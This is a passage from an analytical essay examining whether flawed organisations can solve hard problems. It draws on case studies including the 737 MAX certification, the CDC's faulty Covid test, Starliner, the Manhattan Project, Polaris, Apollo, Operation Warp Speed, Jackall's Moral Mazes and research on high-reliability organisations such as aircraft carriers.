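The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on its behalf. As a result, largely the same people carried out the company's checks and the government's, although the two appeared independent. According to the House committee, at least four of these employees knew about the simulator result, and none told the FAA. Within the FAA, managers also overruled engineers who had concerns about certification.

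The amoral calculator fits this case better than it fits Challenger. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest a $1 million discount per aircraft if such training became necessary. Kroll, Smart and colleagues write in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the version on the MAX differed in important ways. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

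Structural secrecy cannot explain why the aircraft kept flying between the crashes either. After the first one, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The officials with the authority to ground the aircraft had this estimate, but judged that there was time for Boeing to fix the software without grounding it. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

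### The CDC's faulty Covid-19 test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed at something much simpler than building an aircraft or a rocket. In January 2020 it designed a test to detect three stretches of the new coronavirus's genetic material. This is routine work for a specialist laboratory, and researchers in Berlin had already published a test of their own. The CDC's failure is therefore harder to blame on complexity, which the sociologist Charles Perrow uses to explain such failures in his theory of normal accidents.

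The CDC began sending kits to public health laboratories in early February. Within days, many reported that the kits gave a signal on samples with no virus in them. CDC scientists later found two faults. Synthetic viral material had contaminated one component, and the ingredients of another could react with each other and produce a false signal.

The broadcaster NPR reported in November 2020 that, according to an internal review, a final quality check had indicated that the CDC's coronavirus test kits could fail 33% of the time, and the CDC had released them anyway. The CDC seems not to have passed this warning on to the laboratories that received the kits, which had to discover the fault themselves.

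The bad batch of CDC tests might not have mattered much if other laboratories had been free to use their own. But once the government had declared a public health emergency, they needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for most of February the FDA had authorised only the CDC's test. At the end of the month the FDA relaxed this requirement, and the CDC told laboratories they could leave out the most troublesome component of its test. By then the United States had lost about three weeks of wide testing while the virus was spreading.

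Haste and weak quality control spoiled the CDC's test kits, and a rule designed to keep out bad tests left the country with no alternative to the faulty kits. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the rule was a hierarchy at a time when delaying a good test could do far more harm than approving a bad one. Normalisation and greed explain little here. The whole episode took about two months, too short for a long series of lucky escapes, and nobody at the CDC stood to gain from a test that did not work.

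### Starliner and the lessons of Challenger

NASA rewrote its procedures after Challenger, and again after it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts in 2003. In June 2024 it launched two astronauts on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. The crew regained enough control to dock after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after about nine months instead of the planned eight to fourteen days.

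In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's report, for which the team had interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the report names three root causes, none of them purely technical. NASA's early "hands-off approach" to its contractors had left it knowing too little about Boeing's spacecraft. Boeing's engineers had not integrated the design well enough, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry crews, so it was willing to accept more risk from the weaker one.

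Much of this resembles the Challenger accident in 1986. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said investigators of those flights often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix, or accepted an unexplained anomaly. During the 2024 flight, some people felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund described the same position in his testimony about Challenger. The schedule slipped so often that over five years the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that Isaacman also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" from more than 30 launch attempts.

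After the 2019 flight, NASA announced that, before any crew flew, it would interview Boeing staff at all levels to assess the company's workplace culture. The assessment did not prevent the problems of 2024.

The outcome was different in 2024, partly because the doubts reached people with the authority to act, who argued about them for weeks and chose the safer return. One participant recalled yelling in the meetings, and another compared opposing the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". Unlike Boisjoly and Thompson, the dissenters got their way. They also had time, a docked spacecraft and another vehicle to bring the crew home, all of which Thiokol's engineers lacked. The capsule's return suggests that their caution was reasonable. A thruster in its crew module failed on the way down, leaving no spare for that direction of movement, and the loss of one more would have killed anybody on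 board.

NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as Challenger and Columbia, and the classification made headlines. The category also covers any accident that costs more than $2 million, so the shared label exaggerates the flight's resemblance to those disasters. Isaacman was not running the agency in 2024, which made it easier for him to publish a harsh report, since it criticised his predecessors.

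### Choosing cases because they failed

Investigators study these organisations because something went wrong, and looking only at failures can hide a cause as well as exaggerate one. In the teleconference before Challenger's launch, somebody pointed out that gas had blown past O-rings on a launch at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. That comparison left out the flights without damage, which provided most of the evidence. The Rogers Commission later published the figures for every flight. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage or signs of heat in the main joints between booster segments, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among those seven would be about 1 in 250.

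Accident research usually lacks the equivalent of those 19 flights, because nobody appoints a commission to investigate a company that had no accident. The missing data can matter a great deal. Suppose that 1% of organisations have a disaster, and that 90% of those had normalised some breach of their safety rules. If 60% of the organisations without a disaster had done the same, finding a breach raises an organisation's estimated risk from 1% to only 1.5%, but if 10% had, it raises the risk to about 8%.

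Some failures can be partly compared with successes under similar conditions. NASA's commercial crew programme included SpaceX as well as Boeing, and SpaceX's capsule has carried crews since 2020. NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the programme therefore cannot fully explain Starliner's troubles, though NASA may have watched SpaceX, the newer company, more closely. Similarly, Marshall's habit of resolving problems internally was present during successful shuttle flights as well as Challenger's last. The habit helps to explain why nobody stopped the launch in January 1986, but the joint failed that morning partly because of the cold.

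Hindsight can also bias investigations. In experiments since the 1970s, people who were told how a story ended have rated that ending as more predictable than people who were not told. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order", but the shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers worried about many of them. Investigators looked for warnings about the part that broke. To judge whether managers should have acted on this memo, one would need to know how many equally serious warnings concerned parts that never failed.

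Defenders of case studies have good replies to some of this. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because the records are so complete, and organisations that have not failed do not release such records. They say their cases show how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure. This defence is fair as long as nobody uses the cases to predict failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in all five industries it covered, but researchers who look for normalisation will probably find some in any large organisation.

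Dated documents partly protect against hindsight. Vaughan could follow the O-ring decisions forwards, from memo to memo, and ask what each person knew at the time. A single case can also refute a general belief. The Challenger record shows that competent engineers can follow a careful review procedure and still fail to stop a fault they have documented for years.

### Failing to find a solution and failing to use one

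Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind such disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that people did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. This is mostly true of the four cases here. Without any new discovery, NASA could have waited for a warmer day, Boeing could have compared two sensors, the CDC could have held back its kits, and the government could have let other laboratories use their own tests.

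The claim about hard problems needs something more, because solving an open problem means first finding an answer and then using it. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{solve}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{find})$$

If an organisation has a 5% chance of finding an answer and a 60% chance of using one it has found, its chance of success is 3%. Using every answer it found would raise that only to 5%. These investigations are good evidence that the chance of using a known answer can be well below 100%, even in rich organisations with capable staff, but they contain little about the chance of finding one.

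Investigations of failures also show organisations recovering. After losing Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and flew the shuttle another 110 times, and the joint never caused another loss. But some of the agency's old habits persisted and contributed to the loss of Columbia. NASA had solved the technical problem while its organisation was still defective, but only after a failure that nobody could overlook, and with the chance to try again.

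Starliner is the partial exception, because in February 2026 engineers still did not know the root cause of its thruster failures. But NASA knew before the flight that the thrusters might overheat beyond their tested limits, so it had a reason to delay the flight even though it did not yet know how to fix the problem.

The difference between failing to find an answer and failing to use it is also clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Ray had the right answer about the O-ring joint in 1977. Thiokol's engineers measured the joint's opening differently and disagreed with him in good faith, so their managers had two expert opinions and could not easily choose between them. The two sides eventually agreed to settle the question with an outside test, which was still unfinished when Challenger launched.

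## Histories of hard problems solved by flawed organisations

The strict claim is about problems that nobody has solved yet, so the repair after Challenger does not test it, because NASA already understood the fault. The best candidates for a counterexample are the four American government programmes that built the atomic bomb, put nuclear missiles on submarines, landed people on the Moon and produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year. Historians and auditors have found defects in all four, although they are famous as feats of organisation.

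### The Manhattan Project

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. An atomic bomb needs enough of the right material for this chain reaction to grow very quickly. In 1942 physicists knew of two suitable materials. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is hard to separate, because its atoms weigh only about 1% less than other uranium atoms. Plutonium is easier to separate, but making enough of it required a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built one yet.

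In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who had just taken charge of the Manhattan Project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They thought their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

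Nobody could tell which method would work first, so Groves and his advisers paid for several at once. They built two kinds of plant to separate uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, a laboratory under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked on two main designs for the bomb: a gun design, in which explosives fire one piece of material into another, and an implosion design, in which they squeeze a ball of material from all sides. To save time, Groves had factories built before the research behind them was finished. For its first two years, the Manhattan Project was therefore a set of competing projects, though advocates of a single national AI effort often take it as their model.

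By the spring of 1944 the Manhattan Project was close to failure. It had a workable design for a uranium bomb, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, but neither type of uranium plant was enriching uranium enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, whose atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples from a particle accelerator. In a gun, this plutonium would start the chain reaction before the two pieces met and the bomb would fizzle, so the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

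Some of this trouble came from the organisation. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project, Deke Parsons, who ran the weapons engineering, gave implosion a low priority because the gun seemed so simple. Seth Neddermeyer did the early implosion experiments in relative obscurity, and he and Parsons did not get along. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor was likely to contain the form that caused the problem. But there was also a good reason to concentrate on the plutonium gun. Lenfle explains that scientists expected that if it worked, they could turn it into a uranium gun with minor changes.

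On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun, and within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion. He set up new divisions for the explosives and the bomb's design, with committees to coordinate them. In case the new measurements were wrong, staff had to be able to restart the abandoned work at any point in the next month without losing more than a month's progress. They could move so fast because the small implosion group already existed, and because the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in late 1943 how a faster implosion could be more even.

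The uranium plants recovered in a different way. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing thermal diffusion, another separation method, for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using its product to feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's equipment, and by April 1945 the project's engineers had confirmed that running all three methods in sequence worked best. The methods could be combined because each took in uranium and enriched it slightly. In the usual arithmetic for parallel attempts, which omits this possibility, three methods that each fall short are three failures.

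Groves also kept most people from knowing more than their jobs required. This compartmentalisation protected secrets but could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later recalled that nobody had told staff at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that water slows neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a tank of uranium solution can start a chain reaction with far less uranium than a bomb needs. The staff were planning to store the solution in ways that could have killed them, until the army let scientists from Los Alamos explain the physics.

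The project's leaders discarded thermal diffusion, the Navy's method, at the start because it seemed less promising. Lenfle gives this, rather than secrecy, as the reason the project adopted it late. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about one another's work. Groves tolerated it, mainly for morale.

The implosion bomb worked in its first test, on 16 July 1945, with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Fear of a German bomb had been the reason for the hurry, but Germany had already surrendered. The project solved the problem despite misjudging its most promising design, neglecting the one it came to need, and keeping safety information from the people at risk, so it is a counterexample to the strict claim.

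### Polaris and its planning system

In the late 1950s the US Navy's Special Projects Office developed Polaris, a missile with a range of over a thousand miles that a submarine could launch from underwater. The programme became famous for PERT, a computerised planning system that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another and estimates when each will finish. Many other organisations copied the system.

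Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT served in large part to protect the programme from outside interference. In a later account, he writes that PERT contributed nothing directly to the technical success of Polaris, and that the Special Projects Office cultivated the myth that it did. Laufer (2014) quotes Sapolsky's conclusion that what mattered was whether certain people believed in the system for a time. While they did, the office secured money and priority, and auditors left it alone.

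The elaborate planning system did little planning, but it served the office's goal well by misleading people who might otherwise have slowed the engineers down. Laufer also quotes Davies and Hobday, who attribute the success to inspired leadership, good management and a shared spirit of commitment. They may be right, but people tend to credit inspired leadership once they know a project has succeeded.

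Polaris may also have been a more predictable problem than the bomb. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, argue that the two projects were quite different, although people usually present both as radical innovations. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, whereas the Manhattan Project's managers had to explore several solutions at once.

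### Apollo before and after the fire

Apollo's main contractor, North American Aviation, was building both the spacecraft that would carry the astronauts and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. According to NASA's *Phillips Report*, both were behind schedule and over budget in late 1965, so General Samuel Phillips, the programme's director, led a review to find out why. According to its introduction, the contractor's "continual failure" to make the progress NASA needed prompted the review. Phillips gave his notes to the company's president, but NASA's head, James Webb, apparently did not learn of them until after the Apollo 1 fire.

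There were other warnings. NASA's reliability chief for the spacecraft listed 71 possible points of failure that North American had evidently done nothing to eliminate, according to *Searching for Order*, a chapter of a NASA history of the spacecraft. A presidential adviser had heard of 50 items that might account for 95% of Apollo's unreliability.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, so almost anything in it would burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. It had also used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire. That record gave the same kind of false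 reassurance as the O-rings that were scorched but held on space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

The Phillips review had little direct bearing on the Apollo 1 fire, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo on the review. It mattered politically because it proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed. Phillips had correctly found that the contractor was badly run, but NASA and the contractor had both accepted the hazard that killed the crew.

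After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin's air on the launch pad. George Low took over as manager of the spacecraft and chaired a board that had to approve every change to it. North American replaced the head of its space division. No astronaut flew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

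NASA tested the rocket without a crew in the meantime. The first Saturn V flew well on 9 November 1967. On the next flight, in April 1968, a second-stage engine failed, and crossed wires then shut down a healthy one, so workers were still making wiring mistakes a year after the reforms. Engineers found the causes in ground tests, and the third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December. Two astronauts landed there in July 1969.

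NASA could recover because its worst failure happened on the ground. Investigators could take the burnt spacecraft apart, whereas an identical fire on the way to the Moon would have left much less evidence. North American was already working on an improved version of the spacecraft, and NASA also had money and almost three years left before its end-of-decade deadline.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services set up Operation Warp Speed to develop Covid-19 vaccines faster. The health department included the CDC, which had sent out faulty tests three months earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results twice in early 2021.

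According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials supported six vaccine candidates that used three different technologies. Two of the technologies had never produced a licensed vaccine in the United States, but they were expected to be quick. Developers normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, but these companies overlapped some stages and began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, even though they might have had to throw the doses away.

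The government took on much of that risk by buying in advance. By November 2020 it had made awards worth about $12.8 billion for development and a first 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The terms depended on what each company needed:

- Pfizer took no federal money for development. The government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but would pay only for doses delivered after regulators had authorised the vaccine.
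- Moderna received $430 million towards trials and development, and then a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. It received payments as it reached milestones, and an extra $3 a dose for authorisation by the end of January 2021.
- Sanofi had a contract worth $1.8 billion, also with payments for milestones. It had still not begun the final stage of trials in March 2021.

Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. In trials, each vaccine cut cases by about 95%. By late March 2021, three of the six candidates had authorisation.

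GAO describes the programme as a partnership between two departments, and much of the work happened inside companies that the government did not control. The programme did have its own leaders, who could act quickly, but admirers often overstate how centralised it was by crediting a single accountable command. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but the companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month.

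Giving people the vaccines went worse than developing them. In September 2020, GAO had recommended a national distribution plan with clear coordination. When vaccination began, some state and local officials did not know how many doses they would receive or when. Federal planners had dealt mainly with states, so some local health departments took no part in the planning exercises. In January 2021, the health secretary recommended opening vaccination to everyone over 65. One representative of local officials said communities had done little or no planning for this.

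Operation Warp Speed did well mainly on the part of the problem that required little coordination. Six companies could work on six vaccines without talking to each other, and only one had to succeed. But distribution depended on 64 states, territories and cities, and on thousands of clinics, all of which needed information from somebody else.

### How hard these problems were

Section by section, the three questions about a problem's difficulty give similar answers for all four programmes.

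| | Could people see failures and try again? | Could they divide the work and check each part? | Could they recognise success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Usually, though material for full tests was scarce | Partly: the plants were separable, but the implosion bomb's parts had to work together | Yes |
| Polaris | Yes, with test missiles | Largely | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes on the ground and in uncrewed flights, much less with a crew | Partly: faults between parts caused trouble | Yes |
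| Warp Speed | Yes, in successive trials | Yes for development, less so for distribution | Yes, once trials had enough cases |

An atomic explosion and a person on the Moon were easy to recognise as successes. This made up for a good deal of earlier bad judgement, because a favoured idea that did not work could not pass for a success for long. Even supporters of the plutonium gun had to give it up when new measurements of plutonium showed it would not work.

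The problems were still hard by any ordinary standard, and these organisations had serious defects while solving them. These cases cannot refute the strict claim if it is limited to problems for which all three answers are no, but that version is much narrower than the claim that hard problems in general require an organisation without defects.

Some steps did have to work the first time. The uranium gun bomb was first tested at full scale when it was used on Hiroshima. According to the Department of Energy, confidence in the design was high enough that an earlier test seemed unnecessary. Engineers already understood guns and had tested prototypes of this one. An organisation can therefore succeed on a first try if it can rehearse nearly everything that matters.

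The physicists also had to settle in advance whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. They correctly calculated that it could not. But in 1954 American weapon designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to a hydrogen bomb's power, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. The earlier success is less reassuring given that some of the world's best physicists could get such a calculation wrong.

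### Money and luck

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a copy of a government history, puts spending on the bomb at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Warp Speed and its successor had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021. Much of this money went to work that produced nothing useful. By April 2021 the government had contracted to buy 1.2 billion vaccine doses, 500 million of them from companies that did not yet have authorisation.

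This spending may not have been wasteful. Suppose each vaccine candidate has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. Three candidates then give a 78% chance of at least one success, and six give 95%. The second three add much less than the first three, which fits what RAND Corporation economists concluded in the 1950s, cited by Lenfle, that the value of extra attempts falls quickly beyond three or four. Money is a partial substitute for good judgement because it lets an organisation succeed without knowing in advance which idea is best.

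However, it cannot make the attempts independent. All the vaccine candidates trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. If there had been a 20% chance that this was the wrong target, the chance of success with six candidates would have fallen from 95% to 76%, and adding more candidates could not have raised it above 80%. The spike protein turned out to be an excellent target. The vaccines also built on earlier research. A military research agency had begun funding Moderna's technology in 2013, and Janssen had already used its own for an Ebola vaccine.

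Apollo was lucky in other ways. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the spacecraft was still carrying its lunar lander, whose supplies kept the crew alive. The same explosion on the way home would have killed them. The Manhattan Project's leaders could not have known in 1942 that implosion would work. According to Atomic Archive, the bomb went from doubtful to probable only between July 1944 and April 1945.

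Money alone is not enough to solve a hard technical problem, although no calculation can divide the credit for a success between money, luck and management. The United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped that a vaccine against HIV would be ready for testing in about two years. Decades of well-funded trials by capable scientists have since failed to produce one that works well enough to use.

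### The failures that people forget

Popular histories of great projects suffer from survivorship bias, so Apollo is far better known than the nuclear-powered aircraft. Accident investigators have the opposite bias, because they study organisations that failed. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, after rival design bureaus had fought for years over money and engines. The Soviet government concealed the programme until the late 1980s, so for a long time anyone comparing Moon programmes could study only the successful one.

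One real success refutes the strict claim that flawed organisations cannot solve hard problems, even if many failures are missing from the record. But this survivorship bias matters a great deal when estimating the odds of success. Suppose 200 flawed organisations attempt similarly hard problems and four succeed. Someone who reads only about those four might conclude that the defects were harmless, although 98% of the organisations failed. We would also need to know how often well-run organisations fail at similar problems to tell how much the defects contributed.

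Comparing countries that attempted the same thing helps a little, because it includes the unsuccessful efforts. Ord (2022) grades each step towards the atomic bomb by how difficult it proved for the major powers. He classes a step as easy if almost any of them could do it in less than a year, and as medium if some of them failed or took years longer. However, the countries also differed in money, raw materials and safety from bombing, so their results cannot isolate the effect of organisation.

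GAO's reports on Warp Speed are less biased towards successes than most histories, because they began covering all six vaccine candidates before anyone knew which would work. But Warp Speed itself attracts attention partly because it succeeded.

Success also distorts how people explain it. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that histories of the Manhattan Project have emphasised the scientists' brilliance. Groves understood that their contribution was crucial but only one of many the project needed. The others included factories, contracts and the supply of materials, which make a less interesting story.

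### Whether they were exceptional where it counted

Defenders of the threshold claim can accept all of these defects and reply that the organisations were exceptional on the few points that mattered. Their best example is the Manhattan Project. Lenfle argues that a project of this kind needs a powerful management in charge of the whole effort. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the whole project, and they had almost unlimited resources and the government's full support. They had recruited many of the best physicists alive. They also kept a backup for their favourite design, and changed course within weeks when the evidence went against that favourite.

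The defects look less important by comparison. Parsons and Neddermeyer disliked each other, but von Neumann and Oppenheimer rescued implosion anyway. Secrecy between sites did limited harm because scientists could talk freely inside Los Alamos, where specialists most needed to combine their knowledge. On this view, an organisation can have many ordinary faults and still succeed if its leaders understand the work, change their plans when they get bad news, and have an alternative ready when the first plan fails.

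This list is plausible and fits the earlier arithmetic on independent safeguards, but it fits the other programmes less well. In Apollo, Phillips's findings reached the contractor's president but apparently not the head of NASA, and the most important changes came only after three people had died. In Warp Speed, the first authorised vaccine came from a company that had refused federal development money and did not let officials observe production in its factories. One could broaden the list to cover both cases, but a list broad enough to fit every success would not rule out much.

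Four successes also cannot show that these points were necessary. Divided leadership may have contributed to the failure of the Soviet Moon programme, but the programme also had less money and lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, in 1966.

A list of what made a project exceptional can be wrong, as the Polaris missile programme shows. Someone who studied the programme in the early 1960s would probably have put PERT, its planning system, near the top. Managers around the world reached that conclusion and copied PERT, although the people who built the missile had hardly relied on it.

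## Fieldwork inside organisations

The managers who copied PERT knew Polaris mostly from the Navy's account. Fieldworkers try to avoid relying on such accounts by spending long periods inside an organisation, watching what people do and talking to them in private. Two bodies of fieldwork from the 1980s reached nearly opposite conclusions. The sociologist Robert Jackall found corporate managers who got ahead by pleasing their superiors and escaping blame. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found sailors, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators who did very dangerous work with hardly any serious accidents.

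### Managers who outran their mistakes

*Moral Mazes* (Jackall, 1988) draws on interviews with managers at every level of a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. Jackall wanted to know which moral rules managers follow at work, rather than those in the company's code of ethics. A former vice-president told him that the right thing in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

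In Jackall's account, hard work and ability did not reliably lead to success, because a manager's fate depended on how bosses and colleagues interpreted his performance. Managers therefore worked hard to show that they shared their boss's outlook. They also thought in the short term, because their bosses did. Jackall recalled one manager who said, "Our horizon is today's lunch" (interview with Laroche, 2006).

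He also told Laroche that big corporations have no system for tracking who deserves credit or blame. (In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), he wrote more cautiously that few do.) An ambitious manager can therefore escape blame for his mistakes. For example, he can raise this year's profit by spending too little on maintenance, win a promotion, and leave his successor to explain why the machines have broken down.

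When a mistake was too big to outrun, people blamed each other. Jackall describes a new industrial process that failed and lost about $50 million. The researchers, who had made part of it work on an experimental scale, blamed the engineers for carrying out their ideas badly, and the engineers blamed the researchers for having bad ideas. An executive choosing between them would have been in much the same position as Wentworth's medieval lord with his two advisers.

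Superiors also avoided learning too much. A boss would ask a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then reply "I think you can do better than that" until the subordinate proposed the solution the boss already wanted. The boss got his way without hearing about the harm it would involve, which spared him what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge". Garicano and Rayo's model of a boss who prefers not to ask predicts very similar behaviour.

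If these habits are common, they would harm any organisation that depends on people reporting problems. But Jackall had good access to only three companies. Another 36 let him gather some material and then refused him full access, and he studied 18 whistleblowers, who are likely to have seen their employers at their worst. He did not compare well-run firms with badly run ones, or measure how much harm the politics did. He has also said that he did no extensive fieldwork in newer, more decentralised firms, although conversations with people who work in them made him suspect that personal ties matter even more there.

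### Whether each layer of management makes things worse

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned Jackall's book into a general theory of how large organisations decay. Raymond Arnold's *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* develops one part of that theory.

Arnold starts with a company of two people, a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets. The executive can see whether the company makes money, and the worker can see whether the widgets work. A middle manager sees less of the profits and the widgets, but still talks to both people. With three layers of middle managers, those in the middle layer never talk to anybody who deals directly with a real problem. Their superiors have to judge them by rough signs of progress, such as reports and slides, and the managers learn to produce them. People who care most about promotion tend to get it, and then promote others like themselves. Arnold thinks that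 after several rounds of hiring, staff may stop noticing the difference between useful work and work that looks useful.

Suppose that 20% of a company's staff care mainly about promotion, and that at each level they are twice as likely as anyone else to get it. They would make up 33% of the first layer of managers, 50% of the second, 67% of the third and 80% of the fourth. If they were only 10% more likely to be promoted, they would make up 27% of the fourth layer. So the hypothesis depends heavily on the size of an effect that nobody seems to have measured. Arnold calls his arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and thinks it fair to ask for empirical work.

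Arnold's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, mostly about friends and colleagues. In the best one, he was building a tool at Spotify to give new employees the right software permissions when he found that a colleague in another office was building an overlapping one. Each could have stopped or merged the projects, but Arnold found himself inventing reasons to keep his own. As he remembers it, both men carried on for about another year and neither quite finished his tool.

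Some managers who read the essay did not recognise their own workplaces in it. One had worked for roughly ten years at a firm whose staff more than tripled in that time, to 10,000. The manager's estimate implies four or five layers of management, which should have been enough for Arnold's effect to appear. In this manager's experience, though, people mostly acted reasonably because playing politics was too much work. The manager did recognise the Spotify story, having seen colleagues avoid decisions that would have helped the business but left them somewhat worse off.

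Another reader, with more than ten years in middle management at large organisations, had seen events like those in many of Arnold's anecdotes but thought he had left out what middle managers are for. The people who make one product may find a shortcut that causes trouble for another product they know nothing about. The factory may want a widget blue because that is easier to make, while marketing wants it red and logistics wants it smaller. The chief executive has no time to settle this and none of the three groups knows enough to, so a middle manager has to do it. The engineers who designed the infusion pump had no manager in that role.

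These replies are anecdotes too, and managers have an obvious reason to think well of management. The second is still a strong objection, because Arnold's model leaves out a drawback of having too few managers. An organisation that removes a layer to stay in touch with its goal may lose the people who connect its specialists.

### Crews that rarely made serious mistakes

In the mid-1980s, the Berkeley team began studying organisations that seemed likely to fail disastrously but had not. Its main sites were US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Researchers now call an organisation a high-reliability organisation if it runs a complex, dangerous operation with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from its hazards.

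*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) follows two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific. A carrier has to launch and land jets on a short, moving runway, among live bombs and aircraft being refuelled with their engines running. Many of the crew are about 20. Almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months, and half the officers leave each year.

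On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could stop all flights on seeing something dangerous, and had a duty to do so. The researchers had expected to hear a constant series of formal orders, because a carrier's formal hierarchy is steep. Nobody punished a sailor for a mistaken stop, and superiors often publicly congratulated one who was right. This keeps warnings from getting lost on their way up through several layers of command, although the Navy has to accept some unnecessary stops.

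In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts lists other practices that the team and later researchers found at the three sites:

- In routine work, decisions followed the hierarchy, but in emergencies and at busy times they moved to whoever had the most relevant expertise, whatever their rank.
- Senior managers watched operations closely and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong.
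- Staff trained continuously, which also helped them learn to trust one another.
- Safety information travelled through several channels at once. Carriers used twenty kinds of communication device.
- Equipment had backups, and people cross-checked one another's decisions.

The arresting gear shows how the cross-checks worked. Four engines control the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and crews must set each engine for that aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook off the aircraft, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, so only a mistake in the tower could affect all four, and the tower had its own checks. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the settings over the radio. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the Navy had worked hard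 to reduce the chance of a common-cause failure.

In April 1987 the aircraft carrier Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings required about a million settings of the arresting gear, and there is no recorded case of a wrong setting destroying an aircraft. If the settings were independent, that record would rule out a risk above about three in a million per setting, at the usual 5% significance level. NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger accident could rule out only a risk above 12% per flight. A carrier crew has much better evidence that its methods work because it repeats the same dangerous task hundreds of times a day.

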